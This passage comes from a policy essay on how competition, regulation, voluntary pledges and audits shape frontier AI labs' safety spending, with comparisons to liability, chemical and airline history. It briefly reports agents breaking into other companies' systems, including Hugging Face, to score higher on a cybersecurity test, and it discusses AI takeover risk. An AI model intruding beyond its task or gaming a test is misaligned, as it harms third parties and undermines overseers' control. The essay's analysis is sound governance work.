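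Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, used language models to play a user, a developer and a regulator. As in the model by Alalawi and colleagues, users in some games could see the regulator's record before deciding whether to trust AI. When the players met only once, showing users this record led to more trust, stricter regulation and safer development with GPT-4o. With Mistral Large and the same payoffs, trust stayed low. A government that relied on only one model could therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion about publishing regulators' records.

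The most detailed of these simulations is *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026). Six simulated AI companies divide their budgets every month among research, safety and product development, and respond to customers, investors, the media and a regulator. In one run, companies put between about 10 and 44 percent of their budgets into safety. The market leader lost 36 percentage points of market share in a single month after a critical incident, and the regulator ordered an audit five months later. These figures are not estimates for real labs, since the paper states that the simulation "predicts no real market".

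Dave and colleagues have mainly used the simulation to study how to design tests of AI models. They have outlined, but not run, an experiment in which a company promises a future level of safety spending and the regulator later checks whether it kept the promise. As a useful safeguard, their method repeats a simulation with simple fixed rules in place of the language models. In their main study, the two versions gave the same direction of effect for 12 of 13 tests. In a smaller study, they gave different results on whether the market became more concentrated.

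Simulations like these can suggest what to look for at real labs and show that a chain of events is possible, but not how likely it is. Their results depend on the payoffs the researchers choose and on the language models' own tendencies.

### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, people play governments and companies in a scenario that an organiser controls. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes one called Intelligence Rising, in which participants play states, such as the US and China, and developers, such as Microsoft and Baidu. Such games allow for negotiation, misunderstandings and surprises, which a simple choice between Safe and Unsafe does not.

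RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* reports on three sessions about a fictional model, FlowGPT, that criminals used for cyberattacks. The government had publicly supported and funded its developer, so acting against the company would have meant admitting its own failure. In the one-lab formula, this disincentive would lower q, the strictness of enforcement, without any change in the law. The organisers then introduced an equally capable competing model that had few safeguards and was free to download. Participants lost their leverage over the first developer, because restricting it would no longer stop the attacks.

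We can't learn from these sessions how often governments protect labs they have funded, because the organisers wrote that conflict into the scenario. The sessions are more useful for finding gaps in a plan. Another RAND report, *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), used exercises about AI and biological threats to list capabilities that governments may need, such as early warning systems. To measure the effect of a rule, organisers would have to run the same scenario many times and randomly vary whether the rule applied.

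### Greenblatt's plans

Experts can also estimate the effect of political conditions directly. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes how much time might be available for safety work at different levels of political will. Misalignment risk here means the risk that AI systems with goals their developers did not intend take control from humans.

| Plan | Political conditions | Time or resources for safety |
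|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government secures a lead | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading company is willing to use its lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | Little support within the company | A small team with limited compute |
| E | Almost no dedicated effort | Almost none |

Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. These figures are one expert's judgment. Mowshowitz notes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that Greenblatt ranked second among 413 entries in a contest to forecast AI progress in 2025. That is a reason to take the estimates seriously, but they can't be checked the way a one-year forecast can, because nobody can observe the same takeover risk under five political systems.

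Gan's figures of 75 percent for a race and 6 percent under a common rule are similar to Greenblatt's, but do not independently confirm them. The 75 percent came from the AI Futures Project, and Greenblatt later worked with that group on a scenario also called Plan A. The scenario centres on a joint US-China regulatory regime, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*.

Greenblatt concludes that people should concentrate on making Plans C and D work, which depends heavily on the staff and leaders of AI companies. Under Plan C, the leading company has to use its lead to work on safety instead of extending it. The race models and the experiment with strangers both give reasons to doubt that it would, and records of how AI companies use their compute could show whether it does.

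## What safety spending data and other industries show

No frontier lab regularly reports how much compute it devotes to safety. Outsiders rely on one disputed pledge, a securities filing, a single week of measurements at Anthropic and a few estimates. Other industries have kept records for decades, and economists have used those records to study how firms respond to liability, the threat of regulation and falling profits.

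### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways to control AI much more capable than people. As Gan recounts, the company promised to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to this problem over the next four years. Less than a year later both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team. About six people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly refused its requests for chips, and that the team's total compute never came close to 20 percent. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. OpenAI has since described the pledge as one to AI safety in general, which would also cover work outside this team.

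Even a lab that meant to keep this promise could have disagreed with its staff about what it required. According to Quartz, one of Fortune's sources said that OpenAI never made clear whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years or 5 percent a year. The pledge also referred to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, not to what it would have later. Suppose it had 100 units then, and that its compute doubled every year:

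| Date | Total compute | Safety share if 20 units go to safety throughout | Safety share if 5 units do |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| July 2024 | 200 | 10% | 2.5% |
| July 2025 | 400 | 5% | 1.3% |
| July 2026 | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| July 2027 | 1,600 | 1.3% | 0.3% |

On either reading, OpenAI could have kept its promise and still be using about 1 percent of its compute, or less, for safety by 2027. But 1 to 2 percent in the first year would have been too low even on the looser reading.

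The number of safety staff is another possible measure. A former colleague told Fortune (2024) that at least eight more researchers had left OpenAI's work on the safety of future, more general AI by August 2024. We can't calculate what percentage left without knowing how many stayed. Leike and at least one of the eight, John Schulman, went to OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

The pledge may be a case of time inconsistency, but chips also became more valuable for other uses as ChatGPT grew, and the people in charge changed. The public record doesn't show which of these mattered most.

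### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic's October 2026 filing doesn't state how much the company spends on safety. According to the filing, as Gan quotes it, the company plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". But its accounts do limit how much compute could have gone to paying customers. Gan sets these limits beside estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's use of compute:

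| Lab and period | Share of compute spending | What the share covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 (Epoch AI) | About 75% | Research and development |
| OpenAI, 2025 (Epoch AI) | About 50% | Research and development |
| Anthropic, 2025 (Epoch AI) | About 60% | Research and development |
| Anthropic, 2025 (filing) | At least 62% | Everything except paying customers |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 (filing) | At least 73% | Everything except paying customers |

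None of these figures separates safety research from capability research, and the shares from the filing also include free users and the company's own use of its models. We can still use them to estimate how much room there is for extra safety work. With the 2026 figures, Gan's model implies that more of the compute for that work should come from capability research, because customers already get so little.

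The only direct figure for safety comes from Gan's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026. Safety took about 6 percent of research compute in one week, based on best-effort labels. For comparison, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued in 2024 that labs should spend at least a third of their research and development budgets on safety and ethical use.

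If research took all of the 73 percent, safety's 6 percent of research would be about 4.4 percent of Anthropic's compute. The company spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, so safety would have received roughly $240 million. A year earlier, total spending was $1.39 billion, and safety would have received about $50 million if it had the same 6 percent of research. Safety spending would have grown almost fivefold in a year without any change in the company's priorities. A researcher who credited the increase to a law passed during that year would be wrong, which is a reason to look at safety's share of spending as well as the amount.

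The amounts will probably keep growing. Forlini (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute, and 1% of that would be more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.

Mowshowitz also thinks that the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. This may be because it was written for investors, who could be put off by them. The filing still discloses that Anthropic has delayed releases and limited access to new models so that safety measures could keep up. A breakdown of compute would not show the revenue Anthropic lost this way.

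### Which work counts as safety

Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers makes the chatbot less likely to give dangerous advice, but also more useful and so easier to sell. A lab can truthfully call this work either safety research or product development.

Suppose a lab uses 100 chips for research. It uses 92 only to make models more capable, 3 only to make them safer, and 5 for work that does both. Its safety share is 8 percent if the mixed work counts as safety and 3 percent if it doesn't. A lab that had always reported 3 percent could comply with a new 8 percent minimum by relabeling the mixed work as safety, without changing how it uses its chips.

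Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose counting all work with any benefit for capabilities as capability work, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would likewise rather misclassify harmless work as capability research than miss some capability research. This approach makes sense for their purpose, which is to slow AI development by limiting its compute, but it would undercount safety investment. A government that used it to set a minimum safety share would also push labs away from mixed work, including work that prevents more harm than pure safety research would with the same chips.

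Under Dean and Larsen's scheme, a lab would log every computing job, who ran it, and which chips it used. AI systems and people would classify the jobs, and the lab might publish the totals every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects classed as non-capability work. An outside auditor would check the results. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that the auditor must confirm both that the visible chips do what the lab claims and that the lab has no hidden ones.

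Dean and Larsen expect the basic version to fail against a lab determined to cheat, but think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If they mean 6 percent of all compute, the error could be larger than Anthropic's whole safety share. Auditors could then verify a cut in capability research from 66 to 20 percent, one of their illustrations, but could not detect a rise in safety research from 4 to 6 percent.

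Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). A lab's total compute is probably easier to verify than how the lab divides it. Commercial secrecy is another obstacle to verifying that division. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), outside reviewers examined internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. It might well redact a detailed breakdown of research compute for the same reason.

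### Ratings by outsiders

Independent ratings avoid some of these problems because they don't rely on budget figures. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies for its *AI Safety Index*. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies received a D or D−. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that is more capable than people.

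OpenAI's grade had risen from a C in the July 2025 edition. The panel works from published policies, test results and companies' survey answers, so a company can raise its grade without spending more on safety if it discloses more about work it was already doing. The assessment that gave OpenAI 75 percent for its release protocols has a similar limitation, since an excellent written protocol can be underfunded. If a law required labs to publish more, their ratings might rise at once even if nothing else changed.

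### Why nobody can yet run a before-and-after test

To find out whether a rule changed safety spending, a researcher needs measurements from before and after it took effect that use the same definition. Data from one week at one lab is not enough. Labs would have to supply any estimates of their spending in earlier years, and by then they would know which answer they wanted to give.

Researchers also need companies to compare the labs with. If labs spend more on safety after a law passes, the cause could be the law, a frightening accident or a new model with more dangerous abilities. In most industries, researchers can compare the firms a law covers with similar firms it doesn't. But a law for frontier AI usually covers all the large American labs, and the companies it leaves out are smaller or foreign and differ in many other ways.

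There are also very few labs. Suppose there are five, each with a safety share that is as likely to rise as to fall in a year without a new law. All five shares would rise by chance about 3 percent of the time, and at least four would rise about 19 percent of the time. A researcher would therefore need to see every lab move in the same direction before taking the result seriously. Even that test assumes that the labs move independently, although they watch each other and respond to the same news.

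Researchers cannot yet measure a rule's effect on safety spending by comparing spending before and after it. That could become possible if several labs started publishing audited figures well before the next major rule.

### Liability and product research

The one-lab formula predicts that a higher expected penalty leads to more safety, until the penalty is so high that the lab drops the product. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993) found a similar pattern in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*. They combined insurance data on the cost of product liability with data on American manufacturers' research spending and new products in the early 1980s. Higher liability costs went with more research and more new products at low and moderate levels, but with less of both at very high levels.

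For the average firm in the data, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15 percent, so a firm that would otherwise spend 2 percent of its sales on research would spend about 2.3 percent. The effect was stronger for research on products than for research on how to manufacture them, which Viscusi and Moore saw as a sign that firms were responding to lawsuits over defective designs.

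This supports the prediction about direction, but the data cover research spending in general and can't separate work on a safer lawnmower from work on a faster one. Firms with different liability costs may also differ in other ways. The larger problem in applying the result to AI is that manufacturers had insurers who had seen many similar injuries and could charge accordingly, while a lab gets no such price signal about a catastrophe that has never happened.

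*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) studies something closer to an experiment. In the 1980s a small company called Vitek made jaw implants coated with Teflon from DuPont. The implants broke down inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990 and could not pay damages, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied only a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won nearly all the cases, but defending them cost far more than it had earned from these sales. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants alarmed other suppliers at about the same time, and several stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

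Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after this change. Implant patents fell by about a third relative to the others. They found no significant effect on patents for the plastics, probably because implants were a small part of the suppliers' business. In 1998 Congress passed a law that protected most suppliers of implant materials from such lawsuits.

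*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* predicts that it makes no difference whether the law places liability on the developer of a general-purpose product or on the specialist who adapts it, because the developer passes the cost on through its fees. DuPont's decision to stop selling Teflon to medical companies weakens this prediction. DuPont could have tried to charge more, but the possible cost of a lawsuit was so large compared with the sale that leaving the market was easier. An AI developer that earns little from medical companies might refuse to serve them for the same reason.

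However, a frontier lab can't leave its main market in this way, and the worst harms from a general-purpose model aren't tied to one small group of customers. Fewer patents also don't necessarily mean less safety. Some of the implants that companies never developed could have saved lives, but others might have failed as Vitek's did.

### Cleaning up before a law arrives

Firms sometimes improve their conduct voluntarily so that the public will not demand a stricter law. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett (2000) model this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. Campaigning for a law is expensive, so people do it only if the law would improve enough on what firms already do. Firms can therefore prevent the law by improving just enough that a campaign is no longer worthwhile.

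The one-lab example can show how this works. Suppose that a law would force the lab to s = 0.8, that the public values safety at 100s, and that there is no fine or other reason for the lab to invest. If a campaign costs 30, people will start one whenever 100(0.8 − s) is more than 30. The lab can prevent this by choosing s = 0.5:

| Cost of a campaign | Safety the lab offers voluntarily | Cost to the lab | Cost to the lab under the law |
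|---|---|---|---|
| 80 or more | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 32 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 24.5 | 32 |

The less it costs the public to campaign for a safety law, the more safety the lab provides voluntarily. If a campaign costs 30 and the law would provide safety worth 80, the public would gain 50 overall. The lab can voluntarily provide safety worth 50, which leaves the public no worse off than the law would and saves the lab 19.5. Maxwell and colleagues show that voluntary action can benefit both sides in this way once the cost of political campaigns is counted.

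One study tested whether companies respond to the threat of regulation, using American data on factories' releases of toxic chemicals. It measured the threat by the size of conservation groups in each state. Releases fell faster in states where these groups had more members and in states where releases had initially been high. This supports the prediction that AI labs respond to laws that don't exist yet, but the evidence is indirect. People who join conservation groups may also put pressure on factories as neighbours, customers or employees.

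The public could also see what the factories were doing, because a 1986 law required them to report their releases every year. Labs face no comparable requirement to report how much safety work they do. If the public can't tell s = 0.5 from s = 0.2, a lab may be able to prevent a law with promises or a good rating instead of actual safety. Campaigners may also underestimate a danger that hasn't hurt anyone yet, which would let a lab offer less safety.

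### An industry pledge without penalties

After a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, chemical companies feared strict new laws. The American industry association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1989. Members promised to follow environmental and safety principles, but for years the association didn't have outsiders check whether they did, or punish members that fell short.

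Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions* (2000), using data on toxic releases from several thousand plants between 1987 and 1996. They found that companies that polluted more than others of their size and type of business were more likely to be members. After joining, they improved no faster than other companies, and by some measures more slowly. In 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that participating companies' plants released about 16 percent more air pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside the programme.

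This weakens the prediction that an industry's shared promise will hold without a penalty. It fits the simulations by Han and colleagues in which some firms agree to be safe and then cheat. It also doesn't contradict Maxwell and colleagues, because the threat of regulation may have led both members and non-members to pollute less, while membership added nothing. A poor performer has the most to gain from a respected label, especially if it can get one without changing its behaviour.

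A pledge could work better among frontier AI labs than in the chemical industry, because a few labs can watch each other more easily than hundreds of chemical companies can, and employees move between labs. But it could also work worse, because there would be no data to show whether labs had broken a pledge about safety research. Every chemical plant had to report its releases, which let researchers expose the failure of Responsible Care.

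### Profits and airline safety

Several of the models suggest that a lab under financial pressure will cut back on safety. Nancy Rose (1990) tested this for airlines in *Profitability and Product Quality*, using the accident records and accounts of 35 large American carriers from 1957 to 1986. Airlines with lower profits tended to have more accidents and incidents afterwards, and the link was clearest for smaller carriers. Rose's estimates imply that an airline whose profit margin rises from 5 to 10 percent of revenue will have roughly 5 percent fewer accidents the following year.

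A fine meant to improve safety could therefore partly backfire by further weakening a company that is already financially weak. But a well-enforced rule could easily outweigh an effect as small as a 5 percent change in accidents. Bad management could also cause both low profits and accidents, in which case raising profits would not reduce accidents.

The history of American airlines also qualifies the prediction that more competition means less safety. In 1978 Congress ended most government control of fares and routes, and competition increased sharply, but accident rates kept falling. The Federal Aviation Administration still set and enforced safety standards for every airline, so none could legally gain an advantage by dropping below them. The race models would predict this result for competition under an enforced minimum.

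Money probably limits the richest AI labs less than it limited small airlines. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public, according to Mowshowitz, so a bad quarter would not force it to cut safety research. Chips and time are scarcer, and a lab can be short of both even while its profits are rising. Airlines also lose passengers after a crash, and their accidents were frequent enough over thirty years for Rose to measure a change of a few percent. A lab's accident record would not reveal the risk of a catastrophe that could happen only once and would harm people everywhere until it was too late.

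## Voluntary commitments in February and September 2026

Labs keep most of their safety spending private, but they publish their safety promises, so anyone can compare one version with the next. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. Less than seven months later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down, and no law required either action.

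### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, the policy required Anthropic to have a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3, for instance, mainly guards against people with modest resources who want a model's help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had publicly promised not to build or release models "capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

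Version 3.0, which Anthropic adopted on February 24, 2026, no longer contains this promise. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, compare the two texts for GovAI, an organisation that studies AI governance. The main differences are:

| | Old policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards are not ready in time | Anthropic pauses | No promise to pause |
| Existing safeguards (ASL-3) | Required | Required, whatever rivals do |
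| Security strong enough to stop states from stealing models | Required for more capable models | Recommended for the whole industry |
| How far ahead the policy specifies safeguards | Two levels | One level |
| Models that can automate AI research | Anthropic has to explain how it has made the risks acceptable | Anthropic has to pursue its own published safety goals |

The rule on automated research also starts later. It used to apply once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. It now applies when a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. In return, Anthropic promised regular risk reports that also cover some unreleased models, and a list of safety goals. It will publicly grade itself on these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments.

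The old promise always had an exception for careless rivals. At first it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards, while pressing the US government to act, if a rival without equivalent safeguards had passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds. Williams and Freund therefore consider all the old commitments conditional in principle.

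Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals had weaker ones. It now begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. Suppose the strong safeguards mean s = 0.8 and the weaker ones s = 0.5. When Anthropic can see what its rivals are doing, the two policies can lead to the same result. When it can't, the old policy keeps it at 0.8 and the new one at 0.5. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 according to Williams and Freund, has written that labs find it very hard to know how good their competitors' safeguards are, so Anthropic may usually be unable to see what its rivals are doing.

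Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to lower its safeguard requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker safeguards.

Such a clause makes a careful lab's minimum standard depend on its least careful competitor. If OpenAI requires 0.8 and a rival releases a model at 0.3, OpenAI could lower its requirement to anything above 0.3 if it met the other conditions, because it has to stay more protective than the rival. A law that then forced only the rival up to 0.6 would also keep OpenAI above 0.6.

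### Two accounts of the February decision

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change:

- **Unclear thresholds.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But the tests did not prove that the risk was high, and longer studies took so much time that stronger models were available before they ended.
- **"An anti-regulatory political climate".** Anthropic had hoped that dangerous capabilities would prompt governments to act. Federal policy had instead moved towards competitiveness and growth.
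- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** A RAND report that Anthropic cites describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible", and likely to require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it could easily comply. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

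Karnofsky gives politics a smaller role. He had been pushing for the change since February 2025, and by the time Anthropic adopted it, he did not consider the poor prospects for regulation new. His main complaint was that the earlier design put staff under pressure to find that a model had not passed one of the higher thresholds, because declaring that it had might have forced Anthropic to stop for years. He felt this pressure himself, though he does not think the staff made any unreasonable decisions. Ball and Ramakrishnan warned of a similar problem in laws that apply only once a model shows dangerous properties, and a lab can evidently create the same problem through its own commitments.

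He also thinks a safety goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. ASL-3 was both, and it led many teams to work on stopping users from tricking models into helping with weapons. The next level was too far out of reach to focus anyone's work.

The two accounts disagree mostly about timing. Karnofsky accepts that a costly slowdown might make more sense with strong and broad political support. In his account, lasting political conditions made the old policy unworkable, but no political event triggered the change. The internal debate had lasted a year, so the weeks before February 24 are the wrong place to look for a political cause.

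Some critics say Anthropic broke a promise. Williams and Freund report complaints that the company had let people believe the commitment to pause was binding and had not corrected them. Karnofsky agrees that Anthropic was responsible for this impression, but points out that the company could always revise the policy. The exception for careless rivals does not fully resolve this criticism, because Anthropic rewrote the policy before the exception was needed and did not use it.

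Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and came to prefer an honest policy to one it would not follow. They still see a drawback. Releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have caused a scandal under the old promise, while a risk report that admits to a high risk and defends the release probably will not. They also worry that other labs will cite Anthropic's example to justify weakening their own policies. If the problem is that no lab can realistically act alone, they argue, Anthropic should by its own logic push harder for regulation.

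### The September call to slow down

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings*. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of other companies, including the AI model host Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

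Late that month, employees of the leading labs published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI down (Fortune, 2026). By July 28 it had 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Amodei also signed it.

On September 12 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for wanting a slower pace. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. And the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. The plan has three steps:

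1. Each lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei wrote that pacing would not mean halting training or technical progress.

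Rivals responded the same day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right" about an hour later. Altman agreed after two and a half hours, and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, agreed by the evening. None of the three specified a speed. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Sacks wrote that failing to do so would show that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to obtain rules that protect companies from competitors.

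### An accord without a speed limit

On September 29 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, the signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is supposed to have four layers of control:

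1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The text leaves open whether Congress should later turn the four layers into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalties and creates no new legal duties.

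Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks treated it as finished, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

OpenAI and Anthropic already had much of what the accord calls for. Both had internal safety reviews, OpenAI had a safety committee on its board, and Anthropic had promised two weeks earlier to admit outside evaluators. Companies such as xAI and Meta, which had received much lower grades in the *AI Safety Index*, probably have to do more to meet the accord. Karnofsky had observed in February that governments find it much easier to require what developers already do than what nobody does yet. The accord fits this pattern, although it is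 not a law.

Gan applies the race model to the accord and concludes that it will not slow the labs. Each lab remains free to choose how much compute goes to capability research, and gains as much as before from arriving early. Audits could still reduce the danger by making labs do more safety research, or by making that research more productive. In the second case, Gan's main example gives these results for three labs:

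| Productivity of safety research | Compute that racing labs put into capability research | Probability of catastrophe if they stayed at 50% | Probability after they respond | Probability under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50% | 75% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 25% higher | 61% | 63% | 66% | 4.9% |
| 50% higher | 78% | 51% | 59% | 4.3% |
| Doubled | 95% | 32% | 44% | 3.5% |

The labs use part of the extra safety to go faster, which cancels between a quarter and a third of the improvement. Even if the accord doubled the productivity of safety research, the labs would be in far more danger than under a common speed limit with no accord. As before, these probabilities follow from the assumed danger of the race. Making the four layers compulsory would not change the result, because each lab would still choose its own speed.

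However, labs in Gan's model choose one research share for the whole race and cannot react to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, labs can sustain a slower pace if they quickly notice when a rival speeds up. Outside evaluators and regular meetings might help them notice, but only if rivals learn what the evaluators find, and the accord does not require companies to publish audit results. The board committees could also hold back individual releases, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, without limiting research.

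The accord requires outside checks, which Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, lacked for years. But a company that fails them faces no sanction from the others, just as members of Responsible Care faced none in its early years.

### When agreeing to slow down may be illegal

American labs might break competition law if they agreed among themselves to limit how fast they develop AI. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of an antitrust investigation alone may deter labs from testing models together or sharing information about dangers, even when this would clearly be beneficial. An article in Lawfare describes a coordinated pause as the most acute form of the problem. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful kinds of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support.

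Six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that labs could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

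The legal risk falls on coordinated restraint, the kind that works best in the race models. Labs that slow down together keep their relative positions but may end up in court. A lab can avoid that risk by slowing down alone, but it then loses ground. In the example from Fudenberg and Koh's model with a hazard of 3 percent a year, pacing was worth 12.5 to each firm and racing 11.1, so both would prefer to race if each faced an expected legal cost of more than 1.4.

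The companies signed the White House accord eleven days after the suit. It covers safety controls but not speed, which makes it legally safer, though nothing public shows that the suit influenced the text. Gan notes that even the regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns. The race model is a reason for courts to treat an agreement on safety or pace differently from one on prices or output, but it does not prove that an exemption would be harmless.

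### Proposals to limit capabilities

Two months after the first essay, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds its own successors, and regulate the pace of frontier AI development more generally. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had taken its own first steps towards these principles and hoped to formalise them over time.

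On November 30 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. To pass each limit, a lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards. The two said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The proposal has the same if-then structure as Anthropic's old policy, but it would apply to several labs at once.

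It also needs a clear way to tell when a model has reached a limit, which the old policy lacked. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Because perplexity is a single number, labs would have less to argue about than they do with tests of biological knowledge.

On December 4 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. Perplexity is easier to measure than Anthropic's old thresholds but less closely related to danger.

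### Did rivals' behaviour change?

One set of preferences could explain both February and September, even though the two look like a reversal. In Gan's main case, a racing lab accepts a month of delay only if it removes at least 8.25 percentage points of cumulative hazard, while under a rule that binds every lab, 0.25 points is enough. A lab that expected a month's delay to remove 3 points would therefore refuse to slow down alone but welcome a limit that bound everyone. Lawfare quotes a market-leading company as expecting to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

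In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop AI development on its own, and in September Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Even in November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That commitment is close to the old promise, but it has no threshold or procedure for deciding when it applies.

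Competition from rivals explains the timing less well. Anthropic had faced competitors without equivalent safeguards since 2023, and OpenAI's clause was ten months old by February. The September replies came after the essay, so they could not have caused it. Altman's remarks in July and the signatures from OpenAI, Google and Meta may have led Amodei to expect a good reception, though only Amodei knows how much that influenced him. In a race with several equilibria, such an expectation can change what developers do even if nobody's costs have changed.

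Karnofsky doubts that the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause by others as an opportunity rather than a reason to slow down too. If that is still true, the September agreement needs enforcement as well as trust.

### Did the labs learn something new?

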